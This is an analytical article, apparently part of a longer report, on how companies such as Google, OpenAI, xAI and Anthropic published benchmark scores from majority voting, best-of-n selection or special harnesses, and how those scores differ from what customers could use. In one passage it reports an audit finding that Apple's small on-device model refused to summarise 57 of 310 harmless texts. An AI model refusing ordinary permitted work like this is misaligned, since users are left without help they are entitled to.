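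| Plain vote of 32 samples | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Routed vote of 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |

GPT-4 leads in three of the four rows, and Ultra leads only with the method that Google used for its headline score. Only the routed score in the table exceeds 89.8%, so the claim about human experts depends on it too.

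Google had a fair reason to report the routed score, because it was the best result it could get from Ultra. The 90% figure is useful to someone building a medical question-answering system who has the budget for 32 samples per question and a set of questions for tuning. In the first and last rows, which are more relevant to someone choosing a model to ask once, Ultra was level with GPT-4 or behind it.

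Those two rows also show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. In both, GPT-4 answered directly, without written reasoning, yet its scores differ by 2.2 points. OpenAI published the 86.4%, while the 84.2% appears to come from Google's own run of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside programs use a model. The prompts may have differed, or OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. Either way, the 0.2-point lead in the first row means very little.

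### The complaint about the announcement

Google's publicity compared Ultra's routed score with GPT-4's five-example score. A 2024 version of Google's product page lists 90.0% for Ultra beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. A footnote says that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques". The GPT-4 figure is labeled "5-shot", but nothing beside Ultra's score mentions 32 samples or a vote.

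Critics noticed within days. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed, though it also argued that poor marketing didn't make Gemini a bad model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, patrickvonplaten's *Gemini vs. GPT4* compared only results with matching set-ups. Ultra was slightly ahead on two tests (53.2% to 52.9% and 83.6% to 83.1%) and behind on two others, including MMLU with five examples. He concluded that Ultra was "not really" better.

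Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's two overall technical leads, replied that the technical report did compare like with like. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he argued that GPT-4 rose only to 87.29% when Google used the same 32-sample method on it, so Ultra still led. This is a good defence of the report, which prints both pairs of scores in one table and explains the method underneath, but a weaker one of the product page, because most people who saw the page would never have opened the report.

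Using the matching figure for GPT-4 would have cut Ultra's lead only from 3.6 points to 2.7. The comparison also omitted the more important fact that GPT-4 scored higher when each model gave a single answer. Comparing voted scores for both models would still have omitted this. A similar dispute arose in 2025 over xAI's launch chart for Grok 3.

Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that companies were publishing comparisons with models they couldn't test. This was truer of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, than of Google, which had run GPT-4 itself. A week after the Gemini announcement, Microsoft used increasingly elaborate prompting to get an MMLU score for GPT-4 that was 0.06 points higher than Ultra's, but it had no access to Ultra and couldn't test the same prompting on it. The method behind Ultra's score was also easy to misunderstand. The Interconnects post called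 the result "32-shot learning", which would mean 32 example questions in the prompt, whereas the technical report's label was "CoT@32", meaning chain of thought with 32 samples.

The comparison on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, was also mixed. The product page put 94.4% for Ultra beside 92% for GPT-4. Ultra's figure came from a majority vote over 32 samples. The technical report's text attributes GPT-4's figure to the same technique, but the report's table lists it as obtained with five worked examples after extra training.

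Google was more careful with MMMU, a test with college-level questions about images. Its announcement gave Ultra's single-attempt score of 59.4%, and the product page compared this with 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The introduction to the technical report used Ultra's voted score of 62.4%. Voting raised Ultra's accuracy on business questions from 56.7% to 62.7%, which moved it from behind to ahead of GPT-4V's single-attempt score of 59.3%. It made no difference to Ultra's accuracy on the humanities and social sciences.

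### What subscribers got in February 2024

The public couldn't use Ultra when Google announced its score. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, received the smaller Gemini Pro in December. Google reported that Pro scored 79.13% on MMLU with the routed method and eight samples, and 71.8% with five examples in the prompt. Both figures are well above what the Carnegie Mellon researchers measured. The blocked answers explain some of the gap, and the researchers' 60.6% with written reasoning isn't comparable with a routed vote.

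Ultra reached the public two months later. Google's *Bard becomes Gemini* announced Gemini Advanced, a subscription that gave access to Ultra 1.0. It cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial and was available in English in more than 150 countries. Google also cited blind ratings in which outside raters preferred Gemini Advanced to leading rival chatbots. Such ratings are closer to evidence about ordinary use than an exam score is, but the announcement gave no figures for them. The exam result reappeared in news coverage, where TechRadar's *Bye-bye, Bard* introduced Ultra 1.0 with the claim that it outperformed human experts.

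None of Google's descriptions of the product mention a majority vote. In a July 2024 version of *An overview of the Gemini app*, Manyika and Hsiao explain that the chatbot drafted several responses to a prompt, removed any that failed a safety check, ranked the rest by quality and showed the highest-scoring one. This method, a form of best-of-n, could select a clear, well-organised reply with the wrong answer even if most of the other drafts had the right one. Google published no MMLU score for it, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the ranking made factual answers more accurate.

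Users could look at some of the other drafts themselves. Gizmodo advised readers to click "Show drafts", but said the alternatives might not differ much from the first reply. The feature was available only for some prompts, according to Google's help page. A careful user could compare the drafts and notice a disagreement, but would have only a few to compare, while the MMLU method used 32 samples and a tuned threshold.

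The system Google sold also differed in other ways from the one it tested. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge quoted a notice from Google saying that Gemini Advanced might occasionally send prompts to models other than Ultra. The version of Ultra may have differed too. Before release, Google gave the chatbot models further training, known as post-training, to make them more helpful and safer. The updated technical report marks some of Ultra's benchmark results as coming from a post-trained model, but not the MMLU scores. Those probably came from an earlier version, and post-training could have raised or lowered the score.

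A subscriber who asked an MMLU question would typically have received a single reply, generated with some randomness and including some written explanation. None of the four rows in the table measures this. The closest is probably the greedy score of 84.0%, though the Carnegie Mellon result for Pro suggests that a reply with written reasoning might have done slightly worse.

Ultra's lead didn't last long. *The Gemini 1.5 Report* quotes Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who wrote later in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro was better than Ultra and that 1.5 Flash, Google's fastest model at the time, was roughly equal to Ultra. MMLU no longer separates the leading models, because they all score near the top. Even with 14,079 questions, chance alone can produce a half-point gap between two equally good models.

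## OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 3: scores by consensus of 64 attempts

OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the leading models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that those tests no longer distinguished between them, so OpenAI used the harder AIME competition. On the 2024 exams, o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote of 64 samples and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000.

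### What each o1 score measured

o1's three scores are 74% (pass@1), 83% (cons@64) and 93% (best-of-1,000). OpenAI normally ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting, so a user on a lower setting might get results below 74%. Between the second and third scores, OpenAI both increased the number of samples and replaced the majority vote with a scorer, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the ten-point gain. The scorer probably contributed most, since majority voting on other models had gained very little beyond the first hundred samples.

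In OpenAI's chart, the solid part of each bar showed pass@1 and the shaded part showed the majority-vote score, as the caption explained. The 93% score appeared only in the text. This design is reasonable because readers can see both scores at once, but they need to read the caption to know what the shading means. Three months later, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* called the meaning of the shading "a common missed detail".

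OpenAI opened the announcement by claiming that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the US on this exam. Further down, it based the claim on an average score of 13.9 out of 15, obtained by choosing among 1,000 samples. With a single sample, o1 averaged 11.1, and OpenAI didn't say where that would have placed it.

ChatGPT users couldn't try o1 that day anyway. OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview, which had much lower scores on AIME 2024.

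| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI's earlier model) | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |

Someone who read about the 93% and then opened ChatGPT got o1-preview (the middle row), which solved about 45% of the problems when asked once. Voting helped o1-preview the most, since GPT-4o's most common answer was usually wrong and o1 had fewer errors left to fix. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its score on the biology questions fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

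### How much one problem counts

Each answer on an AIME exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, which suits voting. But an exam has only 15 problems, so scores change in large steps. One problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a single exam, or 3.3 points when a year's two exams are combined. The 83.3% for o1 matches 25 correct answers out of 30.

Drawing 64 samples per problem reduces the effect of luck on the model's answers, but there are still only 30 problems. A model that solves 82% of such problems on average could easily score 7 points higher or lower on a new set of equal difficulty, depending on which problems came up. When two models are tested on the same problems, some of this luck affects both, so the comparison between them is a little steadier than either score. Even so, a gap of three or four points between them is only one problem.

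### The Grok 3 chart

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, days after that year's AIME. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on the new exam with "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". It compared this with the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released less than three weeks earlier. The o3-mini score came from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics competitions, and was based on single attempts. The table gives the AIME 2025 scores from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

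| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini at high effort | 86.6% | not in the chart |

o3-mini beat both Grok models when each model had one attempt, but both beat it when they had 64 attempts and it still had one. On the 30 problems, Grok 3 led o3-mini by the equivalent of two problems with voting and trailed it by nearly three without. Grok 3 mini led Grok 3 by 4.7 points on single attempts but trailed it by 2.5 with voting, so the voting scores could mislead even a customer choosing between xAI's own models.

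xAI did publish the single-attempt scores, and it did label the 93.3%. But it didn't explain the label in its post, and "our highest level of test-time compute" sounds like a setting on the product. A little further down, xAI told readers that to use Grok 3's reasoning they should "just press the Think button". Nothing in the post suggests that the button started 64 attempts and counted the answers. Developers couldn't yet build the vote themselves either, because xAI planned to open Grok 3 to outside programs only in the following weeks.

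Viewers of the launch video had to work some of this out themselves. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces an X post from 18 February whose author guessed that the light blue part of the bars showed "best of N scores". If so, the user reasoned, Grok 3 was at about the level of o1. The guess was close, but the scores came from majority voting.

### OpenAI's objection and xAI's reply

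Two days later, OpenAI's Boris Power accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He wrote that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation, though he called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model". According to LatestLY, another OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini's score at cons@64.

The complaint about the missing score was fair, but Power's broader claim went too far. Although the single-attempt figures support him on AIME 2025, xAI had also reported results on questions about images, and o3-mini couldn't read images.

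Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that Power was "completely wrong" and that xAI had "just used the same method you guys used". He had a point, because OpenAI had published shaded bars for o1 and did so again when it launched o3-mini on 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). But as Data Phoenix noted, OpenAI was making a different argument. It compared its own models and gave the older one the benefit of 64 votes. The chart showed that o3-mini at high effort could beat o1 with one attempt against o1's 64. This uneven comparison made the new model's lead look smaller, whereas xAI's made its new model look better than a competitor's.

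People use a chart of rival models to decide which company to pay, so it needs the same scoring rules for every bar. Google had made a similar mistake in 2023, when it put Gemini Ultra's 32-sample score beside a GPT-4 score obtained without voting. xAI couldn't have copied a majority-vote score for AIME 2025 from OpenAI's launch post, because o3-mini came out before the exam. But it could have ranked the models by single attempts. It probably could also have collected the votes itself, because OpenAI had already opened o3-mini to some outside developers, and 64 samples for each of 30 problems is only 1,920 replies.

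Babuschkin's reply is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI than as a defence of xAI. Neither company's shaded bars showed the accuracy a subscriber could expect from asking a question once, and OpenAI's had been confusing readers for months.

Another X user quoted by LatestLY thought o3-mini's single-attempt score deserved more scrutiny too. OpenAI let users choose low, medium or high effort, and the model writes more reasoning at the higher levels. *Reasoning in High Gear*, a news article on the launch, notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much more. One attempt at high effort may therefore use several times as much computing as one at low effort, so comparisons of single attempts don't necessarily compare models using the same amount of computing. A single-attempt score at high effort still describes something a customer can get, because any paying ChatGPT user could select high effort and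 ask once.

The 93.3% score soon appeared without its consensus-of-64 label. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, another news article, reported that Grok 3's reasoning models had outperformed o3-mini while using a "large but unspecified" amount of computation, although xAI had specified 64 samples for its AIME 2025 score. The leaderboard in Longterm Wiki's *AIME 2025* ranks Grok 3 first of seven models with 93.3% and describes the scoring only as "accuracy". Grok 3's single-attempt score would place it fifth.

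### Epoch AI on the Grok 4 charts

The arguments over xAI's next model, Grok 4, were about tools and marking. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls some of the company's launch charts misleading. xAI had paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. xAI had reported higher scores on AIME and on HMMT, another school competition, for a version of Grok 4 that could run Python. The organisers set these problems for students to solve by hand, and a computer makes some of them much easier.

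One AIME 2025 problem asks how many ordered triples of positive integers a, b and c, none larger than 729, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 2,187. A short program can check the possibilities. Without a program, Grok 4 found the correct answer in 2 of 100 attempts. That spring, OpenAI (2025) had also reported that its model o4-mini, using Python, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 in single attempts and 100% with a vote of eight. It told readers not to compare these scores with those of models without tools.

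Epoch AI's other complaint was about the USAMO, a much harder contest in which students write full proofs. xAI reported 62% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents in parallel, but xAI's own staff marked the proofs. Internal markers may be more generous with partial credit, and Epoch AI thought one of the solutions to the two hardest problems deserved less of it. Epoch AI added that other companies also marked their own models' proofs, and that neither complaint changed its overall view of Grok 4. On AIME and HMMT, xAI's results were statistically indistinguishable from MathArena's.

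A program can't count votes among written proofs, so for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena had Grok 4 write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one through a knockout tournament. Human judges then graded the winner. Many of the solutions gave only a final answer with no proof. xAI suggested a short prompt that got Grok 4 to write longer solutions, and its score rose from 12% to 21%.

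Epoch AI also found that Grok 4 did worse on one question in the web app than through xAI's API, a difference that matters more to ordinary users. Epoch AI asked how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones in one trip if each stone weighs 75 pounds and each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. Dividing the total weight by 2,000 gives three trucks, but each truck can carry only 26 whole stones, so the answer is four. Grok 4 got this right in all ten attempts through the API but was wrong about half the time in the web app, and Epoch AI didn't know why.

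### Voted scores as a preview

The best defence of voted scores is that they show what a single attempt will soon achieve. This is plausible, because a model can get a problem wrong fairly often even when it is able to solve it. Grok 3's majority vote was right on 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (93.3%), while its single attempts were right 77.3% of the time, equivalent to about 23 problems. On the problems that account for the difference, the correct answer was already the model's most common one. Better training only has to make the model give that answer more often, which should be easier than training it to solve new kinds of problems.

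The forecast soon came true for OpenAI's own models. In September 2024, o1 needed 64 samples to reach 83.3% on AIME 2024. Less than five months later, o3-mini reached at least that level in a single attempt at high effort. The description of the chart in OpenAI's launch post gives its score as 83.6%, while the encyclopedia article *O3 mini* gives 87.3%. The lower figure is practically a tie with o1's score, and the higher one is a lead of about one problem.

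Paying ChatGPT users were the first to get roughly the AIME score that o1 had needed majority voting to reach, because they could switch o3-mini to high effort. ChatGPT ran o3-mini at medium effort by default, including for free users, and OpenAI described its AIME performance at that setting as comparable to o1's.

However, one success doesn't show that voted scores reliably predict the single-sample scores of later models. GPT-4o's voted score was 13.4%, far below the 44.6% that o1-preview reached with one sample after a new kind of training. When models improve this fast, later ones will pass almost any earlier score, whether or not it came from voting. A better test would check whether o3-mini solved the same problems that o1 had solved only by voting, but OpenAI published only total scores. The 2024 problems had also been public for almost a year when o3-mini came out, so it may have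 seen some of them in training.

### What falling prices add

Cost gives the defence a second argument. A vote of 64 is too expensive for most everyday questions, but the price of reaching a given score has been falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate the rate for the research group Epoch AI. They found the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs as much as 64 samples today will cost as much as one sample after

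log 64 / log 13 ≈ 1.6 years,

or about 19 months. For 1,000 samples, as in o1's 93%, the wait would be about two years and eight months, without counting the cost of running the scorer.

Roodman and Bye put the rate of decline at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The rate is about 75-fold a year when a performance level is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A 64-fold drop would take just under a year at the faster of those two rates and about two years and eight months at the slower. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI had a wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

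In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, reaching 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. They caution against reading their numbers as exact and say that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Buyers may save much less than 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices from 86 providers, adjusted for model quality, and found that they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. These results are compatible with Epoch AI's if the price of reaching last year's score falls while customers keep moving to newer models that write much more.

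Estimates like these also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training), the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price change shifted by two-thirds.

The defence is right that a high voted score on problems with short answers is decent evidence that some model will reach that score in one attempt within a year or two. But this doesn't justify xAI's chart. OpenAI's o3-mini was going to have successors too, so a chart meant to preview future scores should have shown its 64-vote score as well as Grok 3's.

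The forecast was also of little use to someone who paid for Grok 3 in February 2025. On problems like those in the AIME, a subscriber who pressed the Think button and asked each question once could expect about 23 wrong answers in every 100, compared with about 7 for the consensus of 64 attempts. The model that eventually matched the consensus score in a single attempt might well come from a different company.

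## OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: scores from systems the public could not use

Once xAI opened Grok 3 to outside programs, a developer could in principle reproduce its consensus score. But other launch scores came from systems that customers could not buy or rebuild. OpenAI's best early results for o3 came from a different version than the one it later released. Anthropic's best results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a separate scoring model that wasn't part of the product.

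### o3 and the grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised to test whether a system can handle problems it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling each enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models did very poorly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

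In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and invited ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI test, to present the model's results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores on 100 unpublished puzzles. OpenAI directed ARC Prize to run the model with two different numbers of samples.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
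|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so the 1,024-sample system cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as a person. Only the six-sample run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit.

The costs are estimates because OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3. ARC Prize has since revised them, and the current estimates assume $80 per million tokens. One revised figure looks like a mistake. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for running six samples on each of 400 public puzzles, and ARC Prize now gives $66,772 for the same run. At $80 per million, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. The costs in the table above do match their token counts.

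Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The larger run took about 170 times as many samples and made roughly half as many errors. It still failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward.

ARC Prize doesn't say how the system turned 1,024 samples into an answer. A majority vote would work, because a program can easily check whether two grids are identical. Chollet guessed that some kind of evaluator model was guiding a search through possible solutions. Because the method is unknown, it would be wrong to call the 87.5% a cons@1024 score.

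### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it differed from the version ARC Prize had tested, which became known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Seven correct answers would have raised the score to only 60%.

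ARC Prize didn't give an official score for high effort, because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, which is close to the preview's results, but it probably wouldn't have done as well on all 100. The answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones the model also failed at lower effort. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, which is probably too low, because many of the runs timed out.

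Several things changed between December and April:

- **Samples.** The preview made at least six attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI said that the preview's level of test-time compute wasn't available in the released product.
- **Model.** The released o3 was a different model. It could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses.
- **Training.** OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. It didn't train the released model on them directly.
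- **Effort.** Customers could choose low, medium or high effort, and going from low to medium raised the score by 12 points.

Only two comparisons isolate one of these four changes. Going from six samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points for the preview, and going from low to medium effort added 12 points for the released model. The fall of almost 23 points from the preview's six-sample score to the released model's medium-effort score reflects all four changes together. It is too large to be luck on 100 puzzles, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it came from the number of samples. Using six samples instead of one might explain part of the fall, but it would have to help an unusual amount to explain all of it.

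The o3 model that people could pay for in April solved about half of these puzzles at medium effort, compared with 87.5% for the preview. Sending it more requests could not turn it into the preview, because the two were different models. The released o3 also scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

The December results were a good forecast of what later models could do. ARC Prize had written that costs would probably fall dramatically over the next few months and years, and that people should plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, at exactly 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%.

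### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 256 samples

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Users could turn on extended thinking to make a single attempt run longer, and Anthropic also tested a system that generated many answers in parallel. This system scored 84.8% on the GPQA science questions and 96.5% on the physics questions alone. For this test, Anthropic used as much computing as 256 separate samples and a model trained to rate answers, with thinking limited to 64,000 tokens.

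At launch, Anthropic also published the score for a single attempt, as it did for AIME 2024 and the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | One attempt | Parallel attempts, then selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.2% | 84.8% | 6.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.3% | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.3% | 8.0 |

The gain on AIME amounts to between five and six of the 30 problems. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic discarded repairs that broke the project's existing tests, then had a scoring model choose among the rest.

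The public could not use any of the systems that produced the scores in the right-hand column. Anthropic wrote that parallel scaling "isn't available in our newly-deployed model", though it was still researching the method. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says extended thinking was available everywhere except on the free plan, so free users couldn't use the mode that produced the single-attempt GPQA score either.

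A developer could send 256 requests and take a vote, but would have needed their own scoring model to copy the rest. It would also have been expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens, including the thinking. If every sample used its full 64,000 tokens, one question would cost

256 × 64,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $246,

compared with 96 cents for a single attempt. The real cost would have been lower because Claude usually stopped before the limit, but the scoring model would have added something.

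At least one other company got similar results by building its own system around the public model. Trae, which makes an AI coding tool, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved between 60.6% and 62.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in single attempts, and that its full system solved 70.6%. Trae was reporting on its own product, but its figures suggest that a company with enough engineers could match the high-compute score, though someone who simply asked Claude to fix a bug still could not.

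### Why a scorer can keep improving after a vote has settled

Anthropic found that the scoring model kept improving results with extra samples "beyond the limits of majority vote". Its charts show GPQA results for both methods and for pass@N.

The accuracy of majority voting levels off once the model's most common answer is clear. A scorer can choose an answer that occurs only once in 256 samples if it rates that answer highest, so extra samples keep helping as long as they add good solutions that weren't in the earlier samples.

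Suppose a model finds a sound solution to a question in one sample out of 100 and makes the same mistake in most of the others. A majority vote over many samples will almost never be right. Suppose the system instead uses a scorer that approves 80% of sound solutions and one in 500 faulty ones. It picks at random among the approved solutions, or among all of them if the scorer approves none. It then succeeds about 12% of the time with 16 samples, 38% with 64, 74% with 256 and 80% with 1,024.

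The scorer's mistakes set the limit. If p is the share of sound solutions, h the chance that the scorer approves a sound one and f the chance that it approves a faulty one, then with unlimited samples the system succeeds with probability

p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f].

With the numbers above, 80% of the approved solutions are sound. If the scorer approved one faulty solution in 50 instead of one in 500, only 29% would be. Drawing more samples produces more sound solutions but also more faulty ones that the scorer approves.

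This example favors the scorer by assuming that each faulty solution has the same small chance of being approved. Real models repeat their mistakes. If the scorer rates the most common mistake highly, it may approve nearly every copy, and the system then gives the same wrong answer as the vote. That may be why both voting and scoring gained very little after the first 100 samples in the 2024 experiments with a small Llama model. Anthropic's result shows that a scorer can do better than a vote on GPQA, but another scorer, or the same one on legal questions, might not.

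### Two cases from 2026 that don't involve voting

A company can also test a different system from the one its customers use without drawing any extra samples. In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. It has about three billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They explain that Apple's technical report gives results for a version with an adapter that developers can't use. An adapter is an add-on trained for a particular task, such as summarising.

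Pandey and colleagues did the audit because of this mismatch, but they didn't measure it. They couldn't test the private version, so they don't know how much better it is, and they don't dispute Apple's results. But a developer who reads those results can't check how well they apply to the general model either.

That model confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, though its summaries of the rest were more faithful to the source than those of three other small models. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong, so it didn't help in spotting errors.

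Repeated sampling was a useful remedy for the mismatch, even though the mismatch has nothing to do with voting. Pandey and colleagues asked each question five times and had the system decline to answer if the samples disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, the rate of confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 2.6%. On factual questions, the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions. Like a vote, this method can't catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. A developer can add it without Apple's help, but the model then has to generate five times as much, which uses some battery life.

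The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one test set-up and 70.3% in another. ARC Prize's report on the previous version of the model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains how the set-ups differ. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. In the provider adapter, software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

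ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, show how much this matters at different effort settings.

| Effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |

The adapter raises the score with fewer tokens because the model can reuse its earlier work, whereas voting uses more tokens to reach a higher score. On the games GPT-6 Astra solved in both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

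OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The objection is fair when comparing models. In the standard set-up, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's table of results lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

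But the adapted score comes closer to measuring a system customers can use than o3-preview's 87.5% did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% because the official test left off two API settings, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses old material. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that it left out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It now publishes both standard and adapted scores. A developer choosing between companies might start with the standard score, while one who has already chosen OpenAI and turned on both settings will learn more from the adapted score.

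Neither score is much evidence of how well the model handles an ordinary request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He thought it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. His post is one writer's collection of reactions, but the complaint is plausible, since a game with a fixed goal doesn't test for this.

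### Should companies publish scores like these?

Publishing results from a system that isn't for sale is useful because it shows researchers whether a method still has room to improve and gives everyone else some warning of what ordinary models may soon do. ARC Prize's advice to plan ahead was useful in December 2024, even though the result behind it cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

Safety testers have a further reason to want these scores. Someone who intends harm can send the same request many times, so a score based on single attempts may understate what they could get from a model. In the post that announced the 84.8%, Anthropic described trials of tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants got further with Claude's help than with online information alone, but every attempt contained a critical failure. How reassuring that is depends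 partly on whether many attempts and a good way of choosing among them could remove such failures.

The case against publishing these scores is that readers will mistake them for the performance of the product they can use, and this did happen. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a newsletter article, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% in "parallel extended thinking mode". The article mentioned that Anthropic was still experimenting with parallel thinking, but a "mode" sounds like something a user can switch on. It compared the score with 84.6% for Grok 3, from a vote over 64 answers, and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort. Claude appears to beat o3-mini by five points, but with one attempt it scored 78.2%, slightly below o3-mini.

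Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* was no clearer. It put "70.3%" beside the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on SWE-bench Verified. The number matches the score from parallel attempts and selection, but nothing near it mentions either. A developer who read it as the success rate of a single request would have overestimated that rate by eight points.

OpenAI also used the name o3 for both the system it showed in December and the model it sold in April. ARC Prize later added a notice to its original post saying that the two weren't the same. In December, even a reader who knew about the 1,024 samples couldn't have known that the model would change too.

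These arguments support better labels more than secrecy. Anthropic's launch figures were better than most because they paired each high-compute score with a single-attempt one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* goes further by plotting each score against its cost and explaining the two set-ups. A company could do the same on its sales pages, printing the score of the version on sale first and the research result after it. Some companies later began selling parallel attempts to subscribers instead.

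## Heavy, Pro and Deep Think modes: parallel attempts sold to subscribers

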